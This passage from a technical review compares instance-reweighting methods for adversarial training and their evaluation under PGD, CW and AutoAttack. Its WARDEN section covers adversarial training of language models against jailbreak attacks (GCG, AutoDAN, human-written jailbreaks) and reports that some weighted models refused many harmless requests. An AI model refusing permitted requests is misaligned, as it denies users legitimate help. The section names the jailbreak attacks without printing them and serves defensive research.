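| MART | 82.28% | 53.50% | 51.59% | 48.40% |

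MAIL-AT beats standard AT by 6.3 points under PGD but loses to it by 2.7 points under the CW attack and 0.7 under AutoAttack. The difference is larger on SVHN, where MAIL-AT gains 10.8 points under PGD and loses 5.5 under AutoAttack. Replacing κ with a continuous margin therefore did not make the reweighted network more robust than the unweighted one, although GAIRAT did even worse under AutoAttack.

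MAIL-TRADES did better, beating TRADES by 2.5 points under AutoAttack but losing 2.2 points on unaltered images. The gain under AutoAttack was 3.4 points on SVHN but only 0.5 on CIFAR-10 with the larger WRN-32-10, and there was no gain on CIFAR-100. MAIL-TRADES differs from MAIL-AT both in the term it weights and in how gentle the weights are, so it is unclear from these results which difference matters.

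MART is 3.5 points ahead of standard AT under AutoAttack but only 0.3 ahead of TRADES, which also penalises changes in the output but without weighting examples. Most of MART's advantage over standard AT may therefore come from the penalty rather than the weighting.

The precision of the score also seems to matter little. Wang and colleagues tried MAIL-TRADES with only two raw weights, 0.8 for images below a threshold margin and 0.2 for those above it. This version reached 50.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.6% for the sigmoid. If two levels do almost as well as a continuous scale, the small number of values that κ can take is unlikely to be GAIRAT's main problem.

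### MMA: a different perturbation for each image

Standard AT uses the same perturbation limit for every image. Ding and colleagues argued that this limit is too large for some images and too small for others. They defined an image's margin as its distance to the decision boundary in the input space, which κ approximates.

MMA, short for max-margin adversarial training, tries to increase this distance for every correctly classified image until it reaches a ceiling, $d_{max}$. Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss at the nearest misclassified point, with a suitable step size, moves the boundary away from the image. MMA therefore needs to find that point and train on it:

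1. Run PGD on each correctly classified image, with the perturbation size stored for that image from the last pass.
2. Search along the line from the image in the direction PGD found, repeatedly halving the interval, for the point where the answer changes.
3. Store the length of that perturbation. If it is below $d_{max}$, train on the perturbed image.
4. Train on the unaltered image as well, with half the weight of the perturbed one. Images that the network already misclassifies enter training only in their unaltered form.

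An image 3/255 from the boundary therefore trains with a perturbation of 3/255, and one 20/255 away with a perturbation of 20/255. Standard AT would use up to 8/255 for both. According to the theory behind MMA, adversarial training raises a lower bound on the margin when the fixed limit is smaller than the margin, as it is for the second image. When the limit is larger, as it is for the first, training raises only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink.

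Ding and colleagues checked this on 500 CIFAR-10 training images, measuring distance by the L2 norm, the straight-line length of the perturbation. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 under standard AT, compared with 20.4% under MMA. Standard AT had also pushed some easy images further from the boundary than its limit of 2.5 required.

The gain in robust accuracy was smaller. Ding and colleagues counted an image as robust only if it survived 320 PGD attacks, ten on the network itself and 310 transferred from the other 31 networks in the study. At the usual limit of 8/255, MMA with a ceiling of 32/255 scored 47.2%, standard AT 46.5% and TRADES 52.9%. At 16/255, MMA's 18.9% was well ahead of standard AT's 12.3% and slightly ahead of TRADES's 18.2%. MMA therefore helped mainly against perturbations larger than those used to train the other two. To check for gradient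 masking, Ding and colleagues also ran a gradient-free attack on 100 test images, and it found nothing that PGD had missed.

An early version of MMA trained on correctly classified images only in their perturbed form. The loss around each image became so flat that PGD got worse at finding the nearest misclassified point. Ding and colleagues therefore added the unaltered images to make the loss steeper.

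MMA is meant to keep learning from hard images, but it perturbs those near the boundary only slightly and misclassified ones not at all. GAIRAT and MAIL-AT attack both at full strength and then raise their weight.

### Evidence that the hardest examples do harm

Several groups have argued that adversarial training already puts too much emphasis on hard examples. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) ranked training images by their average loss under attack throughout training. Some of the hardest CIFAR-10 images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

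Liu and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 images at a time. Networks trained on the easiest images did not show robust overfitting, while those trained on a random selection overfitted as usual. Adversarial training failed on the hardest images, although ordinary training on them still gave reasonable accuracy. When they trained on the whole dataset, the network fitted the easy images first. Late in training, the error on attacked test images rose as the loss on the hardest groups began to fall quickly.

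That timing is only a correlation, but Liu and colleagues also derived the effect in a simple model. Their data come from several clusters, each containing two classes, and $r_k$ measures how far apart the classes in cluster $k$ lie. A linear classifier trained only on cluster $l$ has, with high probability, a robust test error of

$$\mathcal{R}(r_l,\epsilon) = \sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\epsilon\big)$$

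where $p_k$ is the share of data in cluster $k$, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, and $g$ increases with $r_l$. Training on a harder cluster makes $g$ smaller and so raises the error on every cluster, including the hard one. The penalty grows with the perturbation limit ε, which helps explain why hard examples do more damage in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

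Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested the effect by removing training images. They scored difficulty by how often the network misclassified an image during training, and measured robustness with adaptive auto attack (A³), a stronger test than plain PGD. Removing the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%.

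Lee and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A network that trained on the 5,000 hardest images could reach 100% accuracy on their attacked versions, but a network that had not seen them scored 0%. This contrast is partly due to selection, since the hardest images are by definition those that networks tend to get wrong. A second experiment avoids this selection effect by measuring robustness on test images. Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels hardly changed robust test accuracy, whereas giving the 5,000 easiest random labels lowered it steadily. The network seems to have learned almost nothing useful about robustness from the correct labels of the hardest images.

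Dong and colleagues had already shown that TRADES can memorise random labels. When they randomly labelled every CIFAR-10 training image, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. Standard AT failed to converge on the same labels, which they traced to unstable gradients rather than a lack of capacity.

### Reducing the influence of hard examples

Liu and colleagues reversed GAIRAT's weighting by making each image's weight proportional to the probability the model assigns to its true class under attack. They added this to a fast form of adversarial training that reuses perturbations from one epoch to the next. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.2%, compared with a published 44.5% for the same method without weights.

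This scheme gives the most influence to images with $p_y$ near 0.5, and little to the easiest and hardest images. Cross-entropy already gives each image an influence of $1-p_y$, and multiplying by a weight of $p_y$ makes it $p_y(1-p_y)$. The influence is therefore 0.25 at $p_y = 0.5$, but only 0.048 at $p_y = 0.95$ and 0.01 at $p_y = 0.01$.

Lee and colleagues found that removing hard images stopped helping once they had removed about a fifth of the training set, and that the best cut-off changed with the perturbation limit. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), avoids choosing a cut-off by softening the labels instead. It gives the true class a target probability of $1-(1-\lambda)s$, where $s$ runs from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest, and spreads the rest over the other classes. With λ = 0.8, the target would be 1 for the easiest image, 0.8 for the hardest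 and 0.9 for one halfway between.

On CIFAR-10, DPLS raised accuracy under A³ from 51.8% to 54.0% for standard AT and from 54.1% to 55.2% for TRADES. Spreading the same total smoothing evenly over all images gave almost no gain, so the benefit came from concentrating it on the hard ones. Weak attacks can also overstate the gains from favouring easier examples. On SVHN, DPLS raised standard AT's accuracy by 23.7 points under PGD but by only 6.8 under A³.

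*A3T* reduces the influence of misclassified images in another way. It attributes their misclassification to nearby images of other classes, and trains on perturbed versions of the misclassified images that have a lower loss, so that they distort the boundary less.

### Where the two views conflict

The two sides intervene at about the same time, so the disagreement can't be explained by one describing early training and the other late training. GAIRAT and MAIL start weighting at the first learning-rate cut. Lee and colleagues start smoothing ten epochs before it, and Liu and colleagues locate the harm in the late phase that follows. If the network still gets an image wrong at that point, GAIRAT and MAIL-AT give the image more influence, whereas Lee's and Liu's groups recommend giving it less.

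Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "hard". Liu and Lee rank images by their record over many epochs, so the hardest are those the network has almost never classified correctly. κ and the probability margin describe only the current network, so they do not distinguish these images from ordinary ones that are currently near the boundary. The pruning results suggest that the distinction matters. Removing up to the hardest fifth of images helped, but removing more hurt, so moderately hard images are worth keeping. Liu and colleagues likewise found that adding harder images improved robustness as long as training stopped early. The conflict is therefore over the very hardest images, which GAIRAT and MAIL-AT weight most heavily.

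The same distinction may reconcile Liu and Lee with Yu and colleagues, who blamed robust overfitting on small-loss examples. Yu and colleagues sorted examples by their current loss. A hard image that the network has just memorised has a small current loss but a large average loss over training, so it would count as easy by current loss and hard by average loss.

Liu and colleagues also cite GAIRAT's failure under stronger attacks as support for their own view. That is weak evidence, because extreme weights could cause such a failure no matter which images received them.

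The two approaches can also work together when they act on different terms of the loss. Lee and colleagues added DPLS to MART and raised its accuracy under A³ from 52.2% to 53.2%. MART gives low-confidence images extra weight only in the KL term, which doesn't use the label, while DPLS reduces the pressure on the network to fit those images' labels exactly.

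## Weights derived from an explicit training objective

GAIRAT and MAIL convert a difficulty score into a weight using a function chosen to fit an intuition about which images matter. The argument for GAIRAT does not imply that the function should be a hyperbolic tangent or that the weights should span a 22,000-fold range. Other methods derive their weights from an explicit objective for training to minimise.

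### Distributionally robust optimisation

Standard AT minimises the average loss over $n$ attacked training images. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the largest weighted average that an opponent could produce by moving weight between the images, provided the weights stay close to equal. If the KL divergence measures closeness, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ell_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log(n w_i) \le \rho$$

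Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on attacked image $i$, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and $\rho$ is the divergence limit. The divergence is 0 for equal weights and $\log n$ when one image has all the weight. With no limit, the opponent would put all the weight on the image with the largest loss.

To find the opponent's best weights, attach a multiplier $\tau$ to the divergence limit and another, $\nu$, to the requirement that the weights sum to 1. Then set the derivative with respect to $w_i$ to zero:

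$$\ell_i - \tau\left(\log(n w_i) + 1\right) - \nu = 0$$

Since $\tau$, $\nu$ and $n$ are the same for every image, $\log w_i$ equals $\ell_i/\tau$ plus a constant. Rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1 gives

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)}$$

For a fixed $\tau$, training then amounts to minimising $\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \exp(\ell_i/\tau)\right)$. Its gradient is $\sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i$, so each update only needs to compute the losses, turn them into the weights $w_i$ with a softmax and take a gradient step with those weights.

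Suppose a batch contains two images with losses of 0.5 and 2.5. At $\tau = 1$, the ratio of their weights is $e^2$, or about 7.4. A tighter divergence limit requires a larger $\tau$, which makes the weights more even.

| Divergence limit ρ | τ | Ratio of the weights | Shares of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10 | 1.2 | 55% and 45% |
| 0.10 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 72% and 28% |
| 0.33 | 1 | 7.4 | 88% and 12% |
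| 0.69 | 0.1 | 485 million | 100% and almost 0% |

With cross-entropy, $\exp(\ell/\tau)$ equals $p_y^{-1/\tau}$. At $\tau = 1$ the weight is proportional to $1/p_y$, so an image whose true class has a probability of 0.01 gets about a hundred times the weight of one the network classifies correctly with near certainty. The weight keeps growing as $p_y$ falls, whereas the weight functions in GAIRAT and MAIL level off. The images the network gets most wrong therefore dominate, and these are often the ones that Liu's and Lee's groups found harmful.

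Like κ and the probability margin, $\ell_i$ depends on the attack, so a vulnerable image on which PGD got stuck still receives too small a weight.

### Worst-case weights for image classifiers

*Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applies these weights to attacked images in a method called DONE. It replaces the divergence limit with a penalty of preset strength $r$, which has the same role as $\tau$. Over 60 epochs, $r$ starts at 10, drops to 1 at epoch 40 and to 0.1 at epoch 50, so training begins with nearly equal weights and ends with very unequal ones. At $r = 0.1$, two images whose losses differ by 1 have weights as far apart as GAIRAT's largest and smallest.

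DONE is a bilevel method, in which an inner optimisation problem finds the attack and an outer one trains the network under the worst-case weights. Sow and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the perturbation strictly inside the limit, which lets them calculate how the best perturbation shifts when the network's parameters change. They also kept a running average of the exponentiated losses, because a single batch gives a biased estimate of the gradient. They proved that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero, assuming, among other things, that each image has a unique best perturbation. A deep network may not satisfy this assumption, and the proof does not show that the trained network is robust.

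Their CIFAR-10 results come from a ResNet-18. The last column gives PGD-20 accuracy on the three weakest classes.

| Method | Unaltered | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | PGD-20, weakest classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 82.10% | 49.29% | 45.22% | 28.35% |
| MAIL | 83.47% | 55.12% | 44.08% | 37.30% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 41.10% | 37.45% |
| DONE, plain gradient steps | 82.91% | 57.65% | 45.58% | 40.13% |
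| DONE, signed gradient steps | 81.68% | 58.71% | 44.41% | 40.27% |

Under PGD-20, the two versions of DONE beat standard AT by 8.4 and 9.4 points. Under AutoAttack, which can expose gradient masking, one is 0.4 points ahead and the other is 0.8 points behind. DONE's accuracy drops by 12 to 14 points between the two attacks, about as much as for GAIRAT and three times as much as for standard AT, so deriving the weights from an explicit objective did not prevent the pattern that GAIRAT shows. DONE did better on SVHN, where it kept a lead of 2.1 to 2.9 points under AutoAttack.

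Sow and colleagues also present DONE as a way to protect the weakest classes, but they measured this only with PGD-20. The images with the largest weights often showed part of an object or had a confusing background, as in a photograph labelled "deer" that also contains a car.

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, tested loss-based weights with attacks that use no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect the result. Their networks learn from computer-generated scenes, each with 13 to 69 numbers that control its layout, lighting and poses. The attacks search those numbers for the scene with the largest error, instead of altering pixels. The baselines include the exponential weights derived above and CVaR, which trains only on the worst 5% of each batch.

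Neither exponential weights nor CVaR helped much. With about 150 million queries per task, the search found a worst error in human pose estimation of 742 mm after unweighted training, 740 mm with exponential weights and 691 mm with CVaR. Exponential weights helped most on a simple task of finding chairs, where they cut the worst error by a third. A method that searched for difficult scenes during training cut the worst pose error to 389 mm. Weights can only emphasise failures that are already in the batch, and in adversarial training on images, PGD has to find those failures first.

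### WARDEN: reweighting for language models

Yiwei Zhang, Jeremiah Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, applied the same weights to language models. An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount as one can a pixel, but a language model first converts its text into vectors, called embeddings, and these can change gradually. Existing methods perturb the embeddings of a harmful request so as to draw out a harmful answer, and train the model to give the desired answer anyway. One such method, CAT, uses the loss

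$$\ell = \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)$$

where $x$ is the request, $\delta$ the perturbation, $\hat{y}$ the harmful answer and $y$ the desired one. CAT also trains on ordinary requests so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. CAPO is a variant that does without them, and MixAT adds attacks on the text itself.

WARDEN leaves the attack alone and changes only how training combines the losses. It uses a divergence limit $\epsilon$ together with a small fixed penalty $\kappa$, and minimises

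$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \lambda\epsilon + (\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(\frac{\ell_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)\right)$$

Each example's weight is proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa))$, so $\lambda+\kappa$ takes the place of $\tau$. The penalty stops the denominator from reaching zero. One version of WARDEN learns $\lambda$ by gradient descent from a starting value of 5. The other solves for the best $\lambda$ in every batch, which is quick because the expression is convex in $\lambda$. Four of the seven models trained with the second version used a limit of 0.1. With that limit, the weights of the two losses in the earlier example would differ by a factor of only 2.6.

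Yiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests. The table gives the average success rate of four attacks, so lower is better.

| Model and base method | Unweighted | Learned λ | λ solved per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 38.6% | 20.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
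| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 0.0% | 4.5% |

Part of this improvement comes from over-refusal. On Zephyr-7B with CAPO, solving for λ in every batch nearly halved the attack success rate, but the score on 40 harmless requests fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama-3-8B, which had the perfect result, the harmless score fell from 100% to 65%. The large gain on Mistral-7B with CAPO is more convincing because the harmless score fell only from 97.5% to 95%.

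These four attacks could reveal gradient masking because only one of them, GCG, follows the model's gradients. Direct requests and human-written jailbreaks use no gradients, and AutoDAN evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm. Misleading gradients would therefore protect a model only against GCG. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, solving for λ cut the success rate of GCG from 55% to 27.5%, of direct requests from 67.5% to 32.5% and of human-written jailbreaks from 29% to 7.5%. Masking cannot explain the drops for direct requests and human-written jailbreaks. However, the test set is so small that a single request changes the success rate of GCG by 2.5 points.

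On the same model, a limit near 0.1 on how strongly the weights could vary gave the lowest success rate. Larger limits did worse, which Yiwei Zhang and colleagues attribute to too much emphasis on a few high-loss examples. Fixing λ at 5 gave a success rate of 53.6%, worse than CAPO without weights.

### Learning the weights from held-out images

A different objective asks which weights would make the network more robust on images it has not trained on. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, set aside 1,000 training images for this purpose. Their method, BiLAW, trains a small second network, with parameters $\mu$, to assign the weights:

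$$\min_\theta \; \hat{L}_{\mathrm{train}}\big(\theta, \omega(\Delta; \mu^*)\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mu^* \in \arg\min_\mu \hat{L}_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta)$$

Both losses are measured on attacked images. The held-out loss depends on $\mu$ because the weights affect what the classifier learns. The input to the weighting network, $\Delta$, lists the true class's probability minus each class's probability. For the attacked version of image A in the earlier example, it is (0, −0.130, 0.249). MAIL would keep only −0.130. Holtz and colleagues chose the full list because attacks often push an image into a class other than the closest competitor.

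Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training a classifier to completion for every setting of $\mu$. BiLAW approximates it one update at a time:

1. Make a trial update of the classifier with the current weights.
2. Measure the trial classifier's loss on attacked held-out images, and adjust the weighting network to reduce it.
3. Go back to the classifier from before the trial and make the real update with the new weights.

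Step 2 raises an image's weight if the image's loss gradient points in a similar direction to the average held-out gradient, and lowers it if they point in opposite directions. If the average held-out gradient were (2, 1), an image with gradient (1, 1) would gain weight because the dot product is 3, while an image with gradient (−1, 0.5) would lose weight because the dot product is −1.5.

On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-32-10, Holtz and colleagues reported these results:

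| Method | Unaltered | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 85.9% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| GAIRAT | 84.7% | 56.8% | 43.4% |
| Weights set directly by gradient agreement | 86.6% | 52.8% | 42.9% |
| BiLAW | 87.4% | 57.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 83.1% | 53.9% | 52.1% |
| BiLAW-TRADES | 87.1% | 57.4% | 53.6% |

BiLAW's gain in accuracy over standard AT falls from 5.2 points under PGD-20 to 3.4 under AutoAttack. Adding its weights to TRADES raises accuracy by 1.5 points under AutoAttack and 4.0 on unaltered images. The AutoAttack figures come from 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 points and the gain over TRADES is uncertain. On CIFAR-100, that gain was 0.3 points.

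The method in the third row uses the same held-out signal without the weighting network and does worse than standard AT under AutoAttack, so held-out data does not guarantee good weights. The held-out loss also depends on the training attack, so weights that make this attack fail can look as useful as weights that make the network robust.

Holtz and colleagues also tested an attacker that had access to the weighting network and maximised the weighted loss. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 57.3%, so the extra knowledge made the attack slightly weaker. This is weak evidence about gradient masking, because the attack still used PGD and the weighting network plays no part in classifying test images. The AutoAttack results are more relevant.

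### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), Andi Zhang, Xingyu Zhao and Siddartha Khastgir derived weights that fall as the loss rises. They aimed for probabilistic robustness, the chance that the network still classifies an image correctly after a random perturbation. This is a weaker requirement than classifying the image correctly after the worst perturbation within a limit.

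Their objective comes down to the average loss under random noise drawn from a distribution $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ centred on the image. Since plain noise seldom causes a mistake, their method, PAT, draws its perturbations from a distribution that favours high losses:

$$p_{\mathrm{adv}}(x') \propto p_{\mathrm{dis}}(x')\,\exp\left(c\,\ell(x')\right)$$

The method draws samples by combining gradient steps with random noise. An average over these samples would overstate the loss under plain noise. Importance sampling, the standard correction, weights each sample by $p_{\mathrm{dis}}/p_{\mathrm{adv}}$, the ratio of its density under plain noise to its density under the method. This ratio is proportional to $\exp(-c\,\ell)$, which is the distributionally robust weight with the sign of the exponent reversed.

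Andi Zhang and colleagues proved that with enough samples per image, the weighted gradient converges to the gradient of the average loss under plain noise, so applying the correction exactly would undo the attack. In practice, they draw only one sample per image and calculate the weights across a batch of different images. The exact formula would then give almost all the weight to the easiest images, so they replaced $c = 0.42$ with $\beta = 0.001$.

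With that value, the weights are almost equal. Losses of 0.5 and 2.5 give weights that differ by 0.2%, and even a loss of 10 reduces an image's weight by only 1%. At $\beta = 1$, the weight would be $\exp(-\ell) = p_y$, which Liu and colleagues used to favour easier examples.

The next table compares PAT with and without the weights. Probabilistic robustness is the share of random perturbations that the network withstands at the largest of four noise levels, estimated from 100 samples per image.

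| Dataset and network | Probabilistic robustness, without | With | PGD-20, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 79.81% | 80.62% | 32.15% | 32.53% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 79.25% | 82.19% | 31.99% | 31.94% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.83% | 59.78% | 16.84% | 17.50% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 63.98% | 67.12% | 16.92% | 17.26% |

Andi Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains of about three points on the larger network to the weights. It is hard to see how such a small change in the weights could have this effect, and they don't report the spread across random seeds. Another of their results suggests that accuracy varies between runs. When they added the weights to one-step adversarial training, PGD-20 accuracy rose from 0% to 42.6% for the WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at or near 0% in the other three settings.

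Random sampling uses no gradients, so masking cannot inflate the probabilistic figures. But random perturbations rarely find the worst case, so those figures are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker. For worst-case robustness, Andi Zhang and colleagues used PGD-20 and a 20-step CW attack. The CW attack could detect a failure specific to cross-entropy but not masking in general, and they did not run AutoAttack. Even under PGD-20, PAT was less robust than standard AT, with 32.5% accuracy compared with 45.8% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

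### Weighting in adversarial distillation

Adversarial distillation trains a small student network to match a large, robust teacher network on attacked images. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. With one common distillation method, the student reached 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack when its teacher had 73.7%, but 52.2% when its teacher had 56.9%.

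They traced the problem to perturbations that fool the student but hardly affect the teacher. The teacher then answers with near certainty, its outputs carry little more information than the plain labels, and the student overfits. Their method, SAAD, gives such images less weight:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L_{\mathrm{AD}}(x_i, \delta_i), \qquad w_i = -\sum_k p_k^T(x_i+\delta_i)\log p_k^T(x_i+\delta_i)$$

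Here $L_{\mathrm{AD}}$ is the loss of an existing distillation method, $\delta_i$ is the perturbation found by attacking the student, and $p_k^T$ is the probability the teacher gives class $k$. The weight is the entropy of the teacher's output. Teacher probabilities of 0.373, 0.503 and 0.124 give a weight of 0.97, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11.

This weight follows less strictly from an objective than the exponential weights do. Lee and Chung wanted to give more weight to images on which the student's perturbation affects the teacher much as an attack on the teacher would. Checking this would require attacking the teacher as well, so they used entropy as a substitute, which requires no extra computation.

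The experiments compared SAAD with IGDM, the unweighted method it builds on, using averages over three seeds. With the 73.7% teacher and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, the weights raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.9% to 50.3%. The gain was 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With a teacher better suited to the student, the weights raised accuracy only from 52.6% to 52.7%. Switching to that teacher therefore raised accuracy more than adding weights with the stronger teacher did.

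Lee and Chung also checked for gradient masking with RayS, Square and SPSA, three attacks that need only the network's outputs. These results come from a ResNet-18 student and another strong teacher.

| Attack | Unweighted (IGDM) | Weighted (SAAD) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 48.58% | 52.89% | 4.31 |
| AutoAttack | 44.76% | 50.35% | 5.59 |
| RayS | 49.67% | 55.47% | 5.80 |
| Square | 52.01% | 58.61% | 6.60 |
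| SPSA | 53.83% | 60.00% | 6.17 |

The gain was larger under the last three attacks than under PGD-20. It would have shrunk or disappeared under those three if the weights had merely masked the gradients. None of the three lowered SAAD's accuracy below its AutoAttack figure, so these tests give no sign that misleading gradients inflated the result.

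## Evidence that GAIRAT's robustness was overestimated

GAIRAT fails the kind of check that Lee and Chung applied to SAAD. Its published lead over standard AT was measured with PGD-20 and PGD+, which both follow the gradient of the cross-entropy. But on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT was less robust than standard AT against attacks that used the CW loss or rescaled logits, black-box attacks and AutoAttack.

### An early warning in GAIRAT's appendix

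An appendix to *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* compares ResNet-18 networks with different values of λ under PGD-20 and reports that the CW attack reduces their accuracy to around 40%. It gives the same approximate figure for GAIRAT and standard AT, so by this account reweighting did not improve robustness to CW. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between training on PGD examples and testing with CW, and left the problem for future work.

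Later tests found similar accuracy for GAIRAT but higher accuracy for standard AT. On a similar network, Kanai and colleagues measured 40.0% accuracy under CW for GAIRAT and 50.0% for standard AT. The earlier, lower figure for standard AT may come from late in training, when robust overfitting has set in.

In their conclusion, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues concede that GAIRAT does not do equally well against all attacks, and cite a paper that Zhang co-wrote. *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) kept the premise that attackable images are the useful ones, but made more of them by averaging pairs of attackable images. Nearly 90% of the averaged images were also attackable. Half of each batch was still original images with equal weights, so guarded images stayed in training.

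### Rescaling the logits

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) tested GAIRAT with a slightly modified PGD attack that multiplies the logits by a constant α before the softmax when computing the gradient. This scaling keeps the predicted class the same but changes the gradient, which helps the attack when small logits make the cross-entropy gradient unreliable.

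They retrained GAIRAT with its public code on CIFAR-10 alone, because the GAIRAT network with a published AutoAttack score had been trained on extra images. They attacked the retrained network with the original perturbation limit of 0.031.

| Method | PGD-20, reported | PGD-20, α = 10 | PGD+, reported | PGD+, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
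| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

GAIRAT's accuracy was 9.9 points lower than reported under PGD-20 and 7.1 points lower under PGD+. This put it below the reported figures for standard AT.

Some of the change in each row of the table may come from a change of network. The reported figures are last-checkpoint results for networks that Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues trained. For the α = 10 columns, Hitaj and colleagues used their own GAIRAT network and, apparently, publicly available networks for standard AT and FAT.

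A sweep of α from 0.01 to 100 avoids this problem because it compares each network with itself. Standard AT and FAT had their lowest accuracy at α = 1, which is ordinary PGD. GAIRAT had its lowest at α = 10, under both PGD-20 and PGD+. Multiplying the logits by 10 therefore strengthens the attack against GAIRAT but weakens it against standard AT and FAT. An evaluator may still choose the α that gives the lowest robust accuracy for each network, because that accuracy is the tightest upper bound on the network's true robustness.

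The sweep also helps explain why longer attacks had not revealed the problem. Hitaj and colleagues noted that even a 200-step PGD attack with very small steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. With rescaled logits, 20 steps of PGD lowered it further than the 200 steps of ordinary PGD+ had.

They concluded that GAIRAT was more vulnerable than standard AT but kept some real robustness, because its accuracy stayed far above zero. They did not run AutoAttack but suspected that it would also expose the weakness.

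### A controlled comparison with AutoAttack

Kanai and colleagues trained the competing methods themselves and tested them all the same way. They used a small network (PreActResNet-18) and a wide one (WRN-34-10), trained each method three times, and chose checkpoints by accuracy under PGD. The table gives average accuracies on CIFAR-10. Both PGD and CW ran for 100 steps.

| Method | PGD, small | CW, small | AutoAttack, small | PGD, wide | CW, wide | AutoAttack, wide |
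|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 52.5% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 55.1% | 54.0% | 51.9% |
| GAIRAT | 62.0% | 40.0% | 37.7% | 62.9% | 44.4% | 41.8% |
| MAIL | 55.0% | 42.1% | 39.6% | 56.0% | 45.7% | 43.3% |
| MART | 54.0% | 48.7% | 46.9% | 57.2% | 52.1% | 50.4% |
| MMA | 51.6% | 51.0% | 37.2% | 55.7% | 55.4% | 43.1% |

GAIRAT had the highest accuracy under PGD on both networks, but under AutoAttack it was about ten points behind standard AT. It was also 2.6 to 2.9 points behind on unaltered images, so its lower robustness did not come with higher ordinary accuracy. On SVHN and CIFAR-100, it trailed standard AT under AutoAttack by 8.0 and 3.9 points, respectively.

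These results do not depend on unusually uneven weights in GAIRAT. Kanai and colleagues set λ to 3, which makes the largest weight about 56 times the smallest, compared with about 22,000 times at λ = 0. When they repeated the logit-scaling attack, the accuracy of GAIRAT and MAIL again tended to fall as α rose.

MAIL shows a similar pattern to GAIRAT. Under PGD, it beat standard AT by 2.5 points on the small network and 0.9 on the wide one, but under AutoAttack it lost by more than eight points. The MAIL paper had reported a deficit of only 0.7 points on a ResNet-18.

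MART came much closer to standard AT, trailing by 1.1 points on the small network and 1.5 on the wide one. Wang and colleagues had reported that MART was 3.5 points ahead, but their standard AT network reached only 44.9% under AutoAttack, and this weaker baseline explains most of the difference between the two comparisons. MART was slightly ahead of standard AT on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

MMA failed in a different way, with accuracy close to standard AT's under PGD, slightly higher under CW, and about ten points lower only under AutoAttack. Ding and colleagues' much heavier PGD test had not revealed this gap. MMA kept its own training schedule in Kanai's comparison, so its results are less directly comparable with the rest.

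### Other groups' results

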